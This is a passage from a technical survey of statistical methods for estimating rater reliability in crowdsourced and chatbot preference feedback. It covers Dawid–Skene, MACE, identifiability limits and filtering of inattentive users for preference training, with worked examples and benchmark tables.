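P(label l, given truth k) = cⱼ · [1 if l = k, otherwise 0] + (1 − cⱼ) · habitⱼ(l)

With four labels, MACE has four parameters per rater and Dawid–Skene has twelve, so MACE has an advantage when ratings are scarce. With two labels, both models have two parameters per rater and can describe the same raters, as long as no rater is worse than random. The choice between them therefore matters less for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

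Dawid–Skene can also handle spammers who use one label for everything. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) examined a player who gave almost every phrase the same label in Phrase Detectives, an online game in which players label how phrases in a text refer to one another. The model estimated that this player was equally likely to give that label whatever the true label was, so the player's ratings had no effect on the labels it inferred. Raw accuracy is a poor way to detect spammers. Among players who had confessed to spamming, the median accuracy was 55% and the highest were around 74%, while the least accurate honest players scored about 59%.

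Bayesian versions with shared priors reduce the overconfidence in the worked example. They assume that raters come from a common population, estimate how accuracy varies within it, and pull each rater's estimate towards the average, more strongly for people with fewer ratings. Suppose the average accuracy is 70%, and the model gives that average as much influence as ten ratings. Someone who is right three times out of three then gets an estimate of 77% rather than 100%, and someone who is right 90 times out of 100 gets 88%. If we apply the same prior to the six answers above, EM still overturns the majority on answer 6, but it assigns only about a 65% probability to the answer being bad.

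A shared prior can reduce accuracy when raters fall into two groups of very different ability. In Phrase Detectives, a handful of excellent players made most of the annotations, and a large number of much weaker players made the rest. Dawid–Skene with independent raters labelled 94% of phrases correctly, but the version with a shared prior labelled only 89% correctly. Paun and colleagues suggest that a prior with more than one peak might have suited the game better. A chatbot's users could easily be divided in the same way, so a developer should check for this before pulling every user's estimated competence towards one average.

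### How much the models improve on majority vote

*Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2017) tested 17 methods on five datasets of real crowdworkers' answers. Paun and colleagues compared six models on four datasets. Every task had an official answer, and the percentages below show how often each method recovered it.

| Task | Benchmark | Ratings per item | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene |
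|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are two product listings the same? | Zheng and colleagues | 3 | 89.7% | 93.7% |
| Is a tweet positive about a company? | Zheng and colleagues | 20 | 93.3% | 96.0% |
| How relevant is a document? | Zheng and colleagues | 4.9 | 54.2% | 61.3% |
| How adult is a website? | Zheng and colleagues | 8.4 | 36.0% | 36.1% |
| Does one sentence imply another? | Paun and colleagues | 10 | 90% | 92% |
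| Phrase Detectives | Paun and colleagues | 7 | 88% | 94% |
| Which sense does a word have? | Paun and colleagues | 10 | 99% | 99% |
| Which event came first? | Paun and colleagues | 10 | 94% | 94% |

Dawid–Skene beat majority vote by two to seven points on five of the eight tasks and essentially matched it on the other three. On document relevance, a simpler model with one accuracy per rater scored 48.2%, six points below majority vote. GLAD scored 53.6% on the same task and took over an hour and a half to run, compared with eleven seconds for Dawid–Skene.

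A full table of error rates helped with the product listings. Workers could easily tell that two products were different, because one mismatched detail settled it, but they often missed that two differently worded listings described the same product. Only about one pair in eight was a true match. Dawid–Skene could learn that a worker's "same" was stronger evidence than their "different". Its F1 score for finding matches, which combines the share of true matches it found with the share of its reported matches that were correct, rose from 59% to 72%. GLAD, which cannot represent this bias, reached only 60%.

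The failures have different causes. The word-sense annotators were all more than 95% accurate, so there was little to correct. On adult websites, the workers agreed with each other fairly well, but their majority answer matched the official label only 36% of the time. Either the workers shared the same misunderstanding or the official labels defined the categories in an unusual way, and a model that learns from agreement can't fix either problem.

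A developer who wants to weight users needs the estimates of rater competence more than the recovered labels. Paun and colleagues compared each annotator's estimated accuracy with their accuracy against the official answers. On sentence implication, the correlation was 0.89 for Dawid–Skene and 0.90 for MACE, but 0.78 for counting how often each person agreed with the majority. On Phrase Detectives, the figures were 0.88, 0.86 and 0.77. So when many people judge each item, both models rank people well, and noticeably better than counting agreement does.

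More ratings per item improve accuracy up to a point. On the tweets, Zheng and colleagues found that accuracy rose by around 20 points between one and ten ratings per item, then barely changed between ten and twenty. They also found that in all five datasets, most workers answered only a few questions, while a few workers answered a great many. A developer should expect the same pattern from users.

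In *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) compared item response models, which come from exam theory, with majority vote, Dawid–Skene, GLAD and MACE on six datasets. The item response models had the best F1 score on four of the six, but by small margins. In one dataset, about 51 people had labelled each image, and the majority was already right 99.2% of the time. The item response models estimated annotators' abilities almost as well without the official answers as with them, except on the dataset with the lowest redundancy, which had only three labels per image.

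In one of these datasets, on music genres, the average annotator was right 73% of the time, but the majority vote was right only 70% of the time. The average counts each annotator once, whereas a vote gives more influence to people who label more tracks, so the most active annotators were probably among the less accurate.

Better labels don't always produce a better model. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names*, a 2026 study of price statistics, offers some evidence of this from simulations.

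The study replaced the correct training labels with votes from 12 simulated annotators, then trained classifiers on the result. Classifiers trained on Dawid–Skene labels scored 1.2 to 1.8 F1 points higher than those trained on majority labels, but a weaker type of classifier gained less than one point. With real annotators, Wullschleger and colleagues found no method that significantly beat majority labels in both F1 and calibration (how well a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy).

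### Preference data with several judgements per pair

Preference pairs fit the same framework if each pair is an item and its true label is the better answer. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (July 2026), Huang, Zong and colleagues applied Dawid–Skene to pairs that several annotators had judged. They called their method Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO).

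RGPO uses three labels: A is better, B is better, or a tie. It runs EM to estimate a three-by-three table of error rates for each annotator, then assigns each pair its most probable label and discards the ties. An annotator's reliability score is their chance of giving the correct label, averaged over the three possible correct labels. Someone who ignores the answers scores one third.

The method then gives each remaining pair a training weight. Annotators who picked a side vote in proportion to their reliability scores, and the method measures how lopsided the vote is with s, which runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity. The pair's weight in the loss is:

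weight = ½ · (tanh(s) + 1)

This formula gives an evenly split pair a weight of 0.5 and a unanimous one 0.88, so disputed pairs keep more than half the influence of undisputed ones. RGPO also weights votes by the reliability scores themselves instead of their log-odds. If one annotator with a score of 0.9 disagrees with two who score 0.6, the first gets 43% of the vote and RGPO treats the pair as almost evenly split, whereas EM might be fairly confident about it.

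Huang and colleagues used two datasets of real human judgements. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs with four judgements each, from 227 annotators in total. The other dataset is a part of HelpSteer2 that preserves disagreement, and it has 11,824 pairs with up to six judgements each. They trained two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using DPO and two of its variants, SimPO and IPO. An AI judge then compared the trained models' answers with those of older GPT-4 models on two standard tests.

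Adding RGPO improved 32 of the 36 scores, 15 of them by a statistically significant amount. Ten of those 15 were with SimPO, which was unstable on this data. On HelpSteer2, SimPO cut Llama's raw win rate from 32% to 12%, and RGPO raised it only to 26%, so Llama scored higher on this measure without any preference training. The gains with DPO were smaller. The table gives the results for Llama on MultiPref, including versions with parts of the method removed.

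| Training method | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on majority labels | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| DPO without low-confidence judgements | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| RGPO without EM | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| RGPO without pair weights | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain came from EM, but not necessarily from estimating who was reliable. EM also classified 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% under majority vote. RGPO discarded ties, so it trained on about 7,400 pairs instead of 9,200. Huang and colleagues present the 19% drop in training time as an efficiency gain, but the smaller dataset accounts for almost all of it.

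Removing disputed pairs might help even if the developer knew nothing about individual annotators. Huang and colleagues tried to address this by removing judgements that annotators had marked as uncertain, but these made up only 4% of the total. A fairer comparison would remove as many pairs as RGPO does, choosing those with the most evenly split votes. Without that comparison, the results support cleaning preference data more strongly than scoring annotators.

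RGPO also assigns each pair a single best label. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter argue that this is the worst way to use a rating model's output, and that training should use the probabilities themselves. If EM gives a pair a 55% probability of favouring A, that pair would then move the model only slightly towards A.

The HelpSteer2 results are even weaker evidence about individual people, because the dataset doesn't identify its annotators. RGPO treated all judgements in the same list position as if they came from one person. It still improved most scores, but a "reliability" estimated this way may describe a mixture of many people.

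Having too few ratings can make annotators look unreliable, even in MultiPref, which identifies its annotators. Most reliability scores were between 0.5 and 0.8, but a minority of annotators scored below 0.4, close to the one third expected from random clicking. Huang and colleagues traced these low scores mainly to annotators who had judged very few pairs, so the scores reflected a lack of data more than a lack of skill. Few chatbot users will provide as much data as the average MultiPref annotator, who made 184 judgements, each on a pair that three other people had also judged.

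## What feedback data can and cannot identify

Crowdsourcing models rely on items rated by several people and on fairly long rating histories, and chatbot users seldom supply either. Collecting more of their ratings solves only some of the resulting problems.

A parameter is identifiable if only one value of it could explain the data, given unlimited data and a correct model. When a parameter isn't identifiable, EM still returns a number, but that number comes from the starting guess or the assumptions. Below, reliability means accuracy, or attentiveness when users choose between two models' answers.

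### Counting observations and unknowns

When one user rates many answers thumbs up or down, the ratings reveal only the share of thumbs up. That share depends on three unknowns: the share of answers that are good, the user's chance of marking a good answer up, and their chance of marking a bad answer down. A user who marks 70% of answers up could be a perfect judge of a model that is right 70% of the time, or could be clicking up at random 70% of the time.

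If two people rate the same answers, there are four possible patterns (up-up, up-down, down-up and down-down). Their shares must add up to 100%, so only three can vary freely, too few to determine five unknowns. With a third rater, there are seven free shares and seven unknowns.

| Raters per answer | Possible patterns | Observable quantities | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
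| 3 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 9 |

Epidemiologists do the same calculation for diagnostic tests when no perfect test exists. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* (Lewis and Torgerson, 2012) describes how to manage with only two tests by applying both to two populations with different rates of disease. Each population supplies three observable quantities, and the total of six matches the number of unknowns (two disease rates and four error rates). The general rule, due to Hui and Walter and restated in *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland*, is that R tests need at least R / (2^(R−1) − 1) populations. Two tests therefore need two populations, and three tests need one. For a single test the denominator is zero, so no number of populations is enough.

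A chatbot developer could treat easy and hard prompts as the two populations, since the model answers them well at different rates. But the method requires each rater's error rates to be the same in both populations. Nadia's would differ if the populations were medical and coding prompts. Lewis and Torgerson also warn that the method can perform very poorly when the two populations have similar underlying rates, which here are the rates of good answers.

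For labels with more than two categories, *InstanT* (2023) also finds that three informative labels per item are enough to recover the error table, and that fewer are not enough without further structure.

However, matching the number of unknowns doesn't guarantee a single solution. *Use of latent class models to accommodate inter-laboratory variation* (Walter and Franco, 2008) examines results from laboratories in Montreal, São Paulo and London that tested the same women's DNA for a genetic variant. In the original study, pairs of laboratories agreed only 71% to 78% of the time. Walter and Franco point out that the mirror-image solution usually fits such data equally well. Choosing between the solutions is easy for laboratories, because a 90% false-positive rate is implausible for a professional test. It is harder for anonymous users, some of whom may be trying to mislead.

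### From agreement to accuracy, twice over

A simple example shows where the mirror image comes from. Three imaginary raters, Fay, Gus and Hana, judge the same large set of answers, half of them good. Each rater is as accurate on good answers as on bad ones, and their mistakes are independent. Fay and Gus agree on 74% of answers, Fay and Hana on 66%, and Gus and Hana on 62%.

Let θ = 2p − 1 be a rater's edge over chance. The agreement formula from the previous section then gives:

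θ(Fay) · θ(Gus) = 2 × 0.74 − 1 = 0.48

θ(Fay) · θ(Hana) = 2 × 0.66 − 1 = 0.32

θ(Gus) · θ(Hana) = 2 × 0.62 − 1 = 0.24

Multiplying the first two lines and dividing by the third gives θ(Fay)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so Fay's edge is 0.8 and her accuracy is 0.9. The same steps give squared edges of 0.36 for Gus and 0.16 for Hana, so their accuracies are 0.8 and 0.7. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) turns this calculation into an algorithm that can update its estimates as each rating arrives.

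Without Hana, the developer has only the first equation, for the agreement rate between Fay and Gus. A rate of 74% fits accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, 1.0 and 0.74, or 0.846 for both. Hana's ratings must also be informative. If she guesses at random, her edge is zero, she agrees with everyone half the time, and the developer learns nothing about Fay or Gus from her two equations. Bonald and Combes therefore require at least three informative raters.

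But 0.64 has two square roots, so Fay's edge could also be −0.8. Her accuracy would then be 0.1, and the equations would give 0.2 for Gus and 0.3 for Hana. Fay and Gus would both be right on 2% of answers and both wrong on 72%, so they would still agree on 74%. More answers or raters can't show which solution is correct, because swapping "good" and "bad" in the hidden truth and replacing every accuracy p with 1 − p doesn't change the probability of any possible set of ratings.

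Bonald and Combes choose between the two solutions by requiring that the raters' edges add up to more than zero. The usual assumption that most raters do better than chance doesn't guarantee this. For example, suppose two honest raters have accuracies of 0.55 and a saboteur has an accuracy of 0.1. Most of the group is better than chance, but the edges are 0.1, 0.1 and −0.8, which add up to −0.6. An algorithm that assumes a positive total would pick the wrong solution, rating the saboteur as 90% accurate and the honest pair as slightly worse than chance. The closer the true total is to zero, the more data the algorithm needs to pick the right solution.

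*Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2011) offers another way to justify the assumption that raters are better than chance on average, which is to define the truth as whatever most of the crowd would say. This changes the target from accuracy to agreement with the crowd, so a developer who wants to know whether a drug dose is correct can't use that definition.

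Preference pairs have the same ambiguity. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) lets each rater's β be negative to allow for saboteurs. Reversing the signs of all the scores and all the βs then leaves every choice probability unchanged, but a robot trained on the reversed scores learns the opposite of the intended behaviour. In synthetic tests where reliable raters outnumbered adversarial ones, the method found the right direction about 99% of the time. *am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that chatbot rankings can be reversed in the same way.

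A developer can remove the ambiguity with a trusted set, a small collection of items whose correct judgement they know from experts or from checking. If Fay's accuracy is either 0.9 or 0.1, one correct label on a trusted item favours 0.9 by 9 to 1, and three favour it by 729 to 1. Once it is clear whether Fay is usually right or usually wrong, her agreement with Gus and Hana shows which they are. But this works only for raters connected by shared items. Two groups that never judge the same answer each have their own mirror image, so each needs its own trusted items.

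### How much overlap the calculation needs

The calculation above used exact agreement rates, and small errors in them matter. With 100 shared answers, an observed agreement rate is typically off by about five points. If Gus and Hana happened to agree on 57% of answers instead of 62%, the third product would be 0.14 and Fay's accuracy would come out at an impossible 102%.

Bonald and Combes found that the number of items any method needs for a given precision grows roughly as 1 / (α²a⁴), where α is the share of items that each rater judges and a measures how far the best two raters available for comparison beat chance. If α falls from 10% to 1%, the developer needs about a hundred times as many items, because an item provides evidence of agreement between two raters only if both judge it. If the comparison raters are 60% accurate instead of 90%, a falls from 0.8 to 0.2, and the developer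 needs about 256 times as many items.

The assumption that raters make mistakes independently is harder to replace. Two raters who make the same mistakes agree more often than their accuracy alone would explain, so the formula overestimates their accuracy. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026), which considers panels of AI models that may share training data, observes that the Dawid–Skene approach cannot be used without independence. The data then give only a range of possible error rates.

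A middle course is to estimate the correlation as well. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) does this for a single judge that rates each item several times. If the correlation between ratings is known, three ratings per item are still enough. If it isn't, four can leave two solutions, but five are enough in almost every case. When the correlation is perfect, more ratings don't help, because every rating after the first is a copy. A trusted subset lowers the requirement to two ratings per item in the paper's single-correlation model and removes the need to assume that the judge does better than chance.

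Zhang and Martinez tested their statistical model on AI judges. Seven open models each rated every item ten times, and on one set of items those ten ratings carried as much information as one or two independent ones. A statistical model that assumed independence underestimated the judges' total error rate in all 42 settings. Different people's mistakes are presumably less alike than one model's repeated answers, but undetected correlation makes raters look more reliable than they are.

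### One rating per answer

When each answer has only one rating, agreement between users can't be measured because no two users rate the same answer. Each user forms a separate group with its own mirror-image solution. Each new user adds one observable quantity and at least two unknowns, so a larger user base doesn't help identify reliability.

Side-by-side choices give the developer something else to compare. If answer A always comes from the stronger of two models, attentive users should pick it more often than careless ones. Let μ (mu) be the chance that a fully attentive user would pick A, averaged over that user's prompts. Putting μ in place of q in the earlier attentiveness formula and rearranging gives:

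P(picks A) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

Cai and Li point out that votes alone can't determine both unknowns in this formula. Suppose a user is fully attentive, so η is 1, and attentive people prefer model A 60% of the time. The user picks A with probability 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.6. If attentive people always prefer A but the user's η is only 0.2, the probability is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. It is also 0.6 if η is 0.5 and attentive people prefer A 70% of the time. We couldn't tell these three users apart even with a million votes from each.

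If a user picks A 60% of the time, μ must be at least 0.6 for their prompts, because η can't exceed 1. If μ is the same for everyone, this user is also twice as attentive as one who picks A 55% of the time, because 60% is twice as far from 50%. The developer could then rank users by attentiveness without knowing μ, which might be enough for setting relative weights.

A shared μ is a strong assumption, though. A user who mostly asks for capital cities will see two equally good answers nearly every time. Their μ is close to 0.5, and at exactly 0.5 the formula gives 0.5 for every value of η. They will pick A about half the time however carefully they read, so a model that assumes everyone has the same μ will classify them as careless.

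Cai and Li suggest two remedies. One is a prior, such as capping μ at 0.7 when the two models are known to be close. For the user who picks A 60% of the time, this rules out an η of 0.2 but still allows anything from 0.5 to 1. The better remedy is to have experts label a few tens of comparisons and estimate μ from those. This estimate is more precise when the models are far apart. With thirty labels, the typical error is about three points if μ is 0.98 but nine points if μ is 0.6. In the second case, μ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.69, which for the same user is compatible with an η anywhere from 0.53 to 1. Expert labels on a general sample of prompts also can't show that a particular user's μ is unusual.

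Sensitivity to quality has the same problem, because choices depend only on β multiplied by the gap between the scores. Doubling every gap and halving every β doesn't affect the choices. According to *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), margins known in fixed units of score can separate the noise scale from the size of the gap for some sets of comparisons. A single comparison is never enough to separate them.

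The discussion so far has assumed that each user has one level of attention. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) lets attention vary from pair to pair, which makes identification harder. In this model, the log-odds of choosing an answer are a default tendency plus attention multiplied by the true quality gap. Any set of quality gaps can fit the choices exactly, given suitable defaults. If users split evenly between two programs, the programs could be equally good, or one could contain a serious bug that few people notice. Xing calls these cases "hard because close" and "hard because hidden", and the standard Bradley–Terry model treats both as small quality gaps.

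Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when the majority prefers the better answer in every pair. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have true qualities of 2, 1 and 0. At one setting, A beats both B and C with 60% of the votes, while B beats C with 88% because the difference between those two is easy to see. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these results wrongly ranks B first, and more votes would only make that ranking more certain. The model gives each answer a single score, and B's lopsided win over C raises its score by more than its narrow loss to A lowers it.

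Results like these show up in the data as log-odds that don't add up to zero around the loop from A to B to C and back to A. Xing found nonzero sums larger than chance would produce in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models. Voters with different tastes could also cause them, so they aren't proof of uneven attention. Xing also uses data from a perceptual task to illustrate how response times and eye movements can supply information that the choices lack.

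Another way to work around single ratings is to train one scoring model on all users' labels. Hosseini and colleagues prove that raters who never judge the same pair can still be compared through shared scores, up to the global reversal, if the items they compare overlap enough. Their raters judged the behaviour of simulated robots. Chatbot answers are nearly all unique, so any overlap would have to come from the scoring model detecting that different answers are good or bad for similar reasons.

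### How many votes one user must give

Suppose the developer does know μ and wants to tell a careless user with an η of 0.2 from an attentive one with an η of 0.98. The developer is willing to accept 5% of careless users by mistake and wants to recognise 80% of attentive ones. If the careless user picks A with probability p₀ and the attentive one with probability p₁, the usual normal approximation for the number of votes is:

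n = [ (1.645·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842·√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that leave 5% and 20% of the distribution in one tail. The first two values of μ in the table come from pairs of models in Cai and Li's experiments, and the third represents a more closely matched pair.

| μ | Careless user picks A | Attentive user picks A | Votes needed |
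|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 59.6% | 97.0% | 7 |
| 74% | 54.8% | 73.5% | 41 |
| 55% | 51.0% | 54.9% | about 1,000 |

In the middle row, the top of the fraction is 1.19 and the bottom is 0.187. Dividing gives 6.36, and squaring gives 40.4, which rounds up to 41. The approximation is rough for very small numbers, but we can easily check the first row exactly. If we accept anyone who picks A seven times out of seven, a careless user passes with probability 0.596⁷, or 2.7%, and an attentive one with probability 0.970⁷, or 81%.

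The numerator changes little between the last two rows, so the number of votes depends mostly on the square of the denominator. Halving the difference between the two users' habits roughly quadruples the votes needed. Xing finds the same pattern when raters judge which answer is better. For inattentive raters, the number of labels needed grows as 1 / (β²δ²), where β is attention and δ is the quality gap. A rater who is a tenth as attentive has to give about a hundred times as many labels.

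These figures also compare two extremes, and smaller differences take more votes to detect. At a μ of 74%, distinguishing an η of 0.98 from a respectable 0.7 takes about 290 votes. Few users will give that many, so a developer can hope to identify clearly careless users but shouldn't expect to rank the rest precisely.

A 5% error rate is also less reassuring when attentive users are rare. If only one user in twenty is attentive, the test correctly labels 4% of all users as attentive (80% of 5%) and wrongly labels another 4.75% as attentive (5% of 95%), so more than half of the users labeled attentive are careless.

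### Thin overlap in a large crowd

A platform could create some overlap by showing the same prompt and answers to several users. Karger and colleagues studied how little overlap is enough. Their model randomly assigns ℓ raters to each item and r items to each rater. It defines the quality of the crowd, q, as the average of (2p − 1)² across raters, where p is a rater's probability of being correct. If everyone is 70% accurate, q is 0.4², or 0.16. If 30% of raters are perfect and the rest guess at random, q is 0.3.

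Like EM, their algorithm alternates between weighting the votes on each item and updating its estimate of each rater's reliability. When it evaluates a rater on an item, it leaves out that rater's own rating of the item so that the rating doesn't count as evidence for itself. Each item's estimate therefore uses the other ℓ − 1 raters, and each rater's estimate uses the other r − 1 items.

In each full round, the evidence reaching a rater combines (ℓ − 1)(r − 1) times as many ratings. The signal grows by a factor of (ℓ − 1)(r − 1)q, because unreliable raters weaken it along the way. The noise, measured by its variance, grows by (ℓ − 1)(r − 1). Squaring the signal and dividing by the variance shows that each round multiplies the quality of the evidence by (ℓ − 1)(r − 1)q². It therefore improves only if:

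(ℓ − 1)(r − 1)q² > 1

Karger and colleagues found that below this threshold, further rounds made their algorithm worse, and stopping after one round gave essentially a majority vote. EM and other methods behaved similarly. The evidence that the threshold is universal comes from simulations, but they prove that their algorithm needs only a constant factor more ratings than the best possible method when above the threshold.

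If raters are right 70% of the time, (ℓ − 1)(r − 1) must exceed 39, where ℓ is the number of raters per item and r is the number of items each person judges. Each person must then judge at least 21 items if there are three raters per item, and at least 41 if there are two. With one rater per item, the product is zero however many items each person judges, so the threshold cannot be met.

The threshold was roughly right for real people. Karger and colleagues asked 28 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, which of two colours was closer to a third. They estimated q at about 0.175, which implies a threshold of about five raters per item. When they subsampled the answers, their algorithm began to beat majority vote at about eight raters per item.

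Even above the threshold, short rating histories increase the number of ratings needed per item. For a given error rate, that number grows as 1/q if each person judges many items. If each person judges only a few, the developer can't learn who is reliable, and the number grows as 1/q² under their method. For raters who are correct 70% of the time, 1/q is about 6 and 1/q² is about 39.

Choosing carefully which items to show next doesn't improve the worst-case 1/q rate if the developer can't bring back good raters. Karger and colleagues conclude that platforms need a dependable reputation system to benefit from such choices.

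### Learning about the crowd without knowing its members

Two votes from each of many users provide a good deal of information about the group, even though they provide very little about any one user. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, explain this with coins. If a large number of coins are each tossed twice, and a quarter land heads twice, a quarter tails twice and half one of each, nearly all the coins must be fair. A mixture of biased coins with the same average would produce more matching pairs.

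The same reasoning applies to attentiveness. In the first row of the table above, if half of the users are careless and half attentive, users pick A 78.3% of the time on average. If all users were alike, 61.3% (0.783²) would pick A on both of two votes. In the mixed group, 64.8% do, which is the average of 0.596² and 0.970². The excess of 3.5 points is the variance between users, so the rate at which they pick A has a standard deviation of about 19 points. With 10,000 users, the sampling error in the share who pick A twice is typically only half a point, so the developer can be confident that the users differ.

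However, that doesn't show which users are careless. A user who picks A twice still has a 27% chance of being careless. Two votes per user also give only the average and spread of how often users pick A, and many different mixtures of users share the same average and spread. If the developer assumes there are exactly two kinds of user, three votes from each user are enough to recover the size of each group and how often its members pick A. This is the three-rating condition again, with users in place of answers and attentiveness as the hidden label.

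In general, t votes per user identify the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵗ, and nothing more about how p varies. Tian and colleagues proved that, with enough users, these averages are enough to estimate the whole distribution of p with an error proportional to 1/t. They measure error by sorting the true and estimated values of p and averaging the absolute differences between them. Estimating each user's p separately and using the distribution of those estimates gives an error proportional to 1/√t, however many users there are. Quadrupling the votes per user therefore cuts the error to a quarter with the first method and to a half with the second. No method can guarantee an average error below 1/(4t), or five percentage points with five votes per user, because different populations can have the same averages up to pᵗ.

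Psychologists met this problem in the 1960s, when they wanted to estimate the distribution of ability among people who had taken a short test. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) shows that ordinary maximum likelihood achieves the best possible rate when the number of users is much larger than t, so a developer doesn't need a specialised algorithm for this step.

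The recovered distribution can also improve the estimates for individuals, as Tian and colleagues suggest, by serving as the shared prior described earlier. The developer can also use it to decide whether weighting is worth the trouble, since equal weights are fine if users barely differ.

But the distribution describes how often people pick A, and converting that to attentiveness requires dividing by μ − 0.5. A 5-point error becomes 10 points of attentiveness when μ is 0.98, 21 points when it is 0.74, and 100 points, the entire scale, when it is 0.55. The theory also assumes that the number of votes a person gives is unrelated to their reliability, but chatbot users choose how often to rate.

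If a company removes the account code before anyone analyses the ratings, t is 1, and analysts can learn the crowd's average from the data but not whether its members differ.

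## Finding attentive users by pairing a stronger model with a weaker one

Cai and Li define reliability as attentiveness, η, and infer it from side-by-side comparisons. Normally, the same model writes both answers. In their design, a stronger model writes answer A and a weaker one, which can be an older version of the stronger model, writes answer B. People who read both answers should pick A more often than people who click at random. Different users don't have to judge the same item, which makes this the method best suited to chatbot feedback so far.

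### What one user's votes reveal

As before, a user with attentiveness η picks A with probability 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2), where μ is the chance that a fully attentive user picks A. For most of the paper, Cai and Li assume that the developer knows μ, that all users share it, and that each user's η stays the same from prompt to prompt. The developer can then ignore the content of the prompts and answers and needs only n, the number of comparisons each user judged, and k, the number of times that user picked A.

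The developer also needs P(η), the distribution of attentiveness across all users. Cai and Li try two kinds. One has only two types of user, casual and attentive. The other is a beta distribution, a smooth curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each η for one user, up to a constant:

P(η | k, n) ∝ P(η) · [1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)]^k · [1/2 − η(μ − 1/2)]^(n−k)

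Suppose a user picks the stronger model's answer, A, 33 times out of 50, and μ is 0.74. In one of Cai and Li's simulated populations, 80% of users are attentive, with an η of 0.98, and 20% are casual, with an η of 0.2. Attentive users pick A 73.5% of the time and casual users 54.8%. The 33 votes for A favour "attentive" by about 16,300 to 1, but the 17 for B favour "casual" by about 8,900 to 1, so together they favour "attentive" by only 1.84 to 1. Attentive users are four times as common, so the final odds that this user is attentive are 7.3 to 1, a probability of 88%.

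Cai and Li's filtering rule accepts a user if the probability that η exceeds a chosen level is at least 95%. It would reject this user, who is probably attentive. Switching one vote from B to A would raise the probability to 94%, and switching a second would raise it to 97%, enough to pass.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If half the population were casual, the same 33 votes would give a probability of 65%. If μ were 0.98, an attentive user would pick A about 48 or 49 times, so someone with 33 votes would almost certainly be casual. With μ back at 0.74 and the beta distribution that Cai and Li use most, the average η is 0.75 before the developer sees any votes. The 33 votes add very little to this, moving the estimate for this user to 0.74 and reducing its standard deviation from 0.14 to 0.13.

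### Learning the population with EM

The developer doesn't know in advance how many users are casual or how casual they are. EM estimates this from everyone's votes. For the two-type population, the expectation step computes γⱼ, the probability that user j is attentive, as in the example above. The maximization step sets the share of attentive users to the average γⱼ and updates their attentiveness:

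η(attentive) = Σⱼ γⱼ(2kⱼ − nⱼ) / [(2μ − 1) · Σⱼ γⱼnⱼ]

The update for casual users is the same, with 1 − γⱼ in place of γⱼ. If either result is below 0 or above 1, the algorithm sets it to 0 or 1, respectively.

This example works through one round with four imaginary users. The starting guess is that half of users are casual, with η values of 0.2 and 0.98, and μ is 0.74.

| User | Votes for A out of 50 | Probability of being attentive |
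|---|---|---|
| Ira | 26 | 0.6% |
| Jun | 28 | 2.8% |
| Kim | 33 | 65% |
| Lea | 37 | 98% |

The average probability, 42%, becomes the new share of attentive users. Kim counts as 0.65 of an attentive user and 0.35 of a casual one. With these weights, the attentive group picked A 70.5% of the time, so its η is (0.705 − 0.5) / 0.24, or 0.85. The casual group picked A 56% of the time, so its η rises to 0.25. The next round starts from these values. The beta version works the same way, but its steps need numerical methods because they have no simple formulas.

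EM can stop at a local maximum, but Cai and Li prove that their version converges to the true population, given a known, shared μ, as the number of users and the number of votes per user both grow without limit. They also ran it on simulated votes with a μ of 0.8. The table shows the largest relative error among the estimated parameters.

| Users | Votes per user | Error, two types | Error, beta |
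|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 12.0% | 20.3% |
| 400 | 50 | 5.1% | 15.1% |
| 200 | 100 | 2.1% | 20.0% |
| 400 | 100 | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| 800 | 100 | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| 800 | 200 | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Starting from 200 users with 50 votes each, doubling the votes per user reduced the error in describing the user population more in the two-type case, while doubling the number of users reduced it more in the beta case. The paper's text mistakenly reverses these results. Adding more users can't make up for a short history from any one of them.

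The true distribution may have neither shape. When Cai and Li generated users from a curve with two humps, the two-type model still found the two clusters, which is enough for filtering. They also fitted a curve that could follow several different shapes, but they used 4,000 simulated users with 500 votes each.

### The training experiments

Cai and Li then tested whether filtering improves a trained model. They simulated 400 users because, as they put it, "we can't really hire users to annotate the data". Each user made up to 50 comparisons, for about 20,000 in total. With probability η, a user judged attentively, which meant picking the answer that a reward model called Skywork scored higher. Otherwise, the user picked an answer at random.

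The prompts came from two public preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer3. Cai and Li ranked users by estimated attentiveness, kept the top 80% and used DPO to train small open models on those users' choices. The win rate is the share of test prompts on which the trained model's answer beat the untrained model's.

| Model trained | Prompts | Population | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
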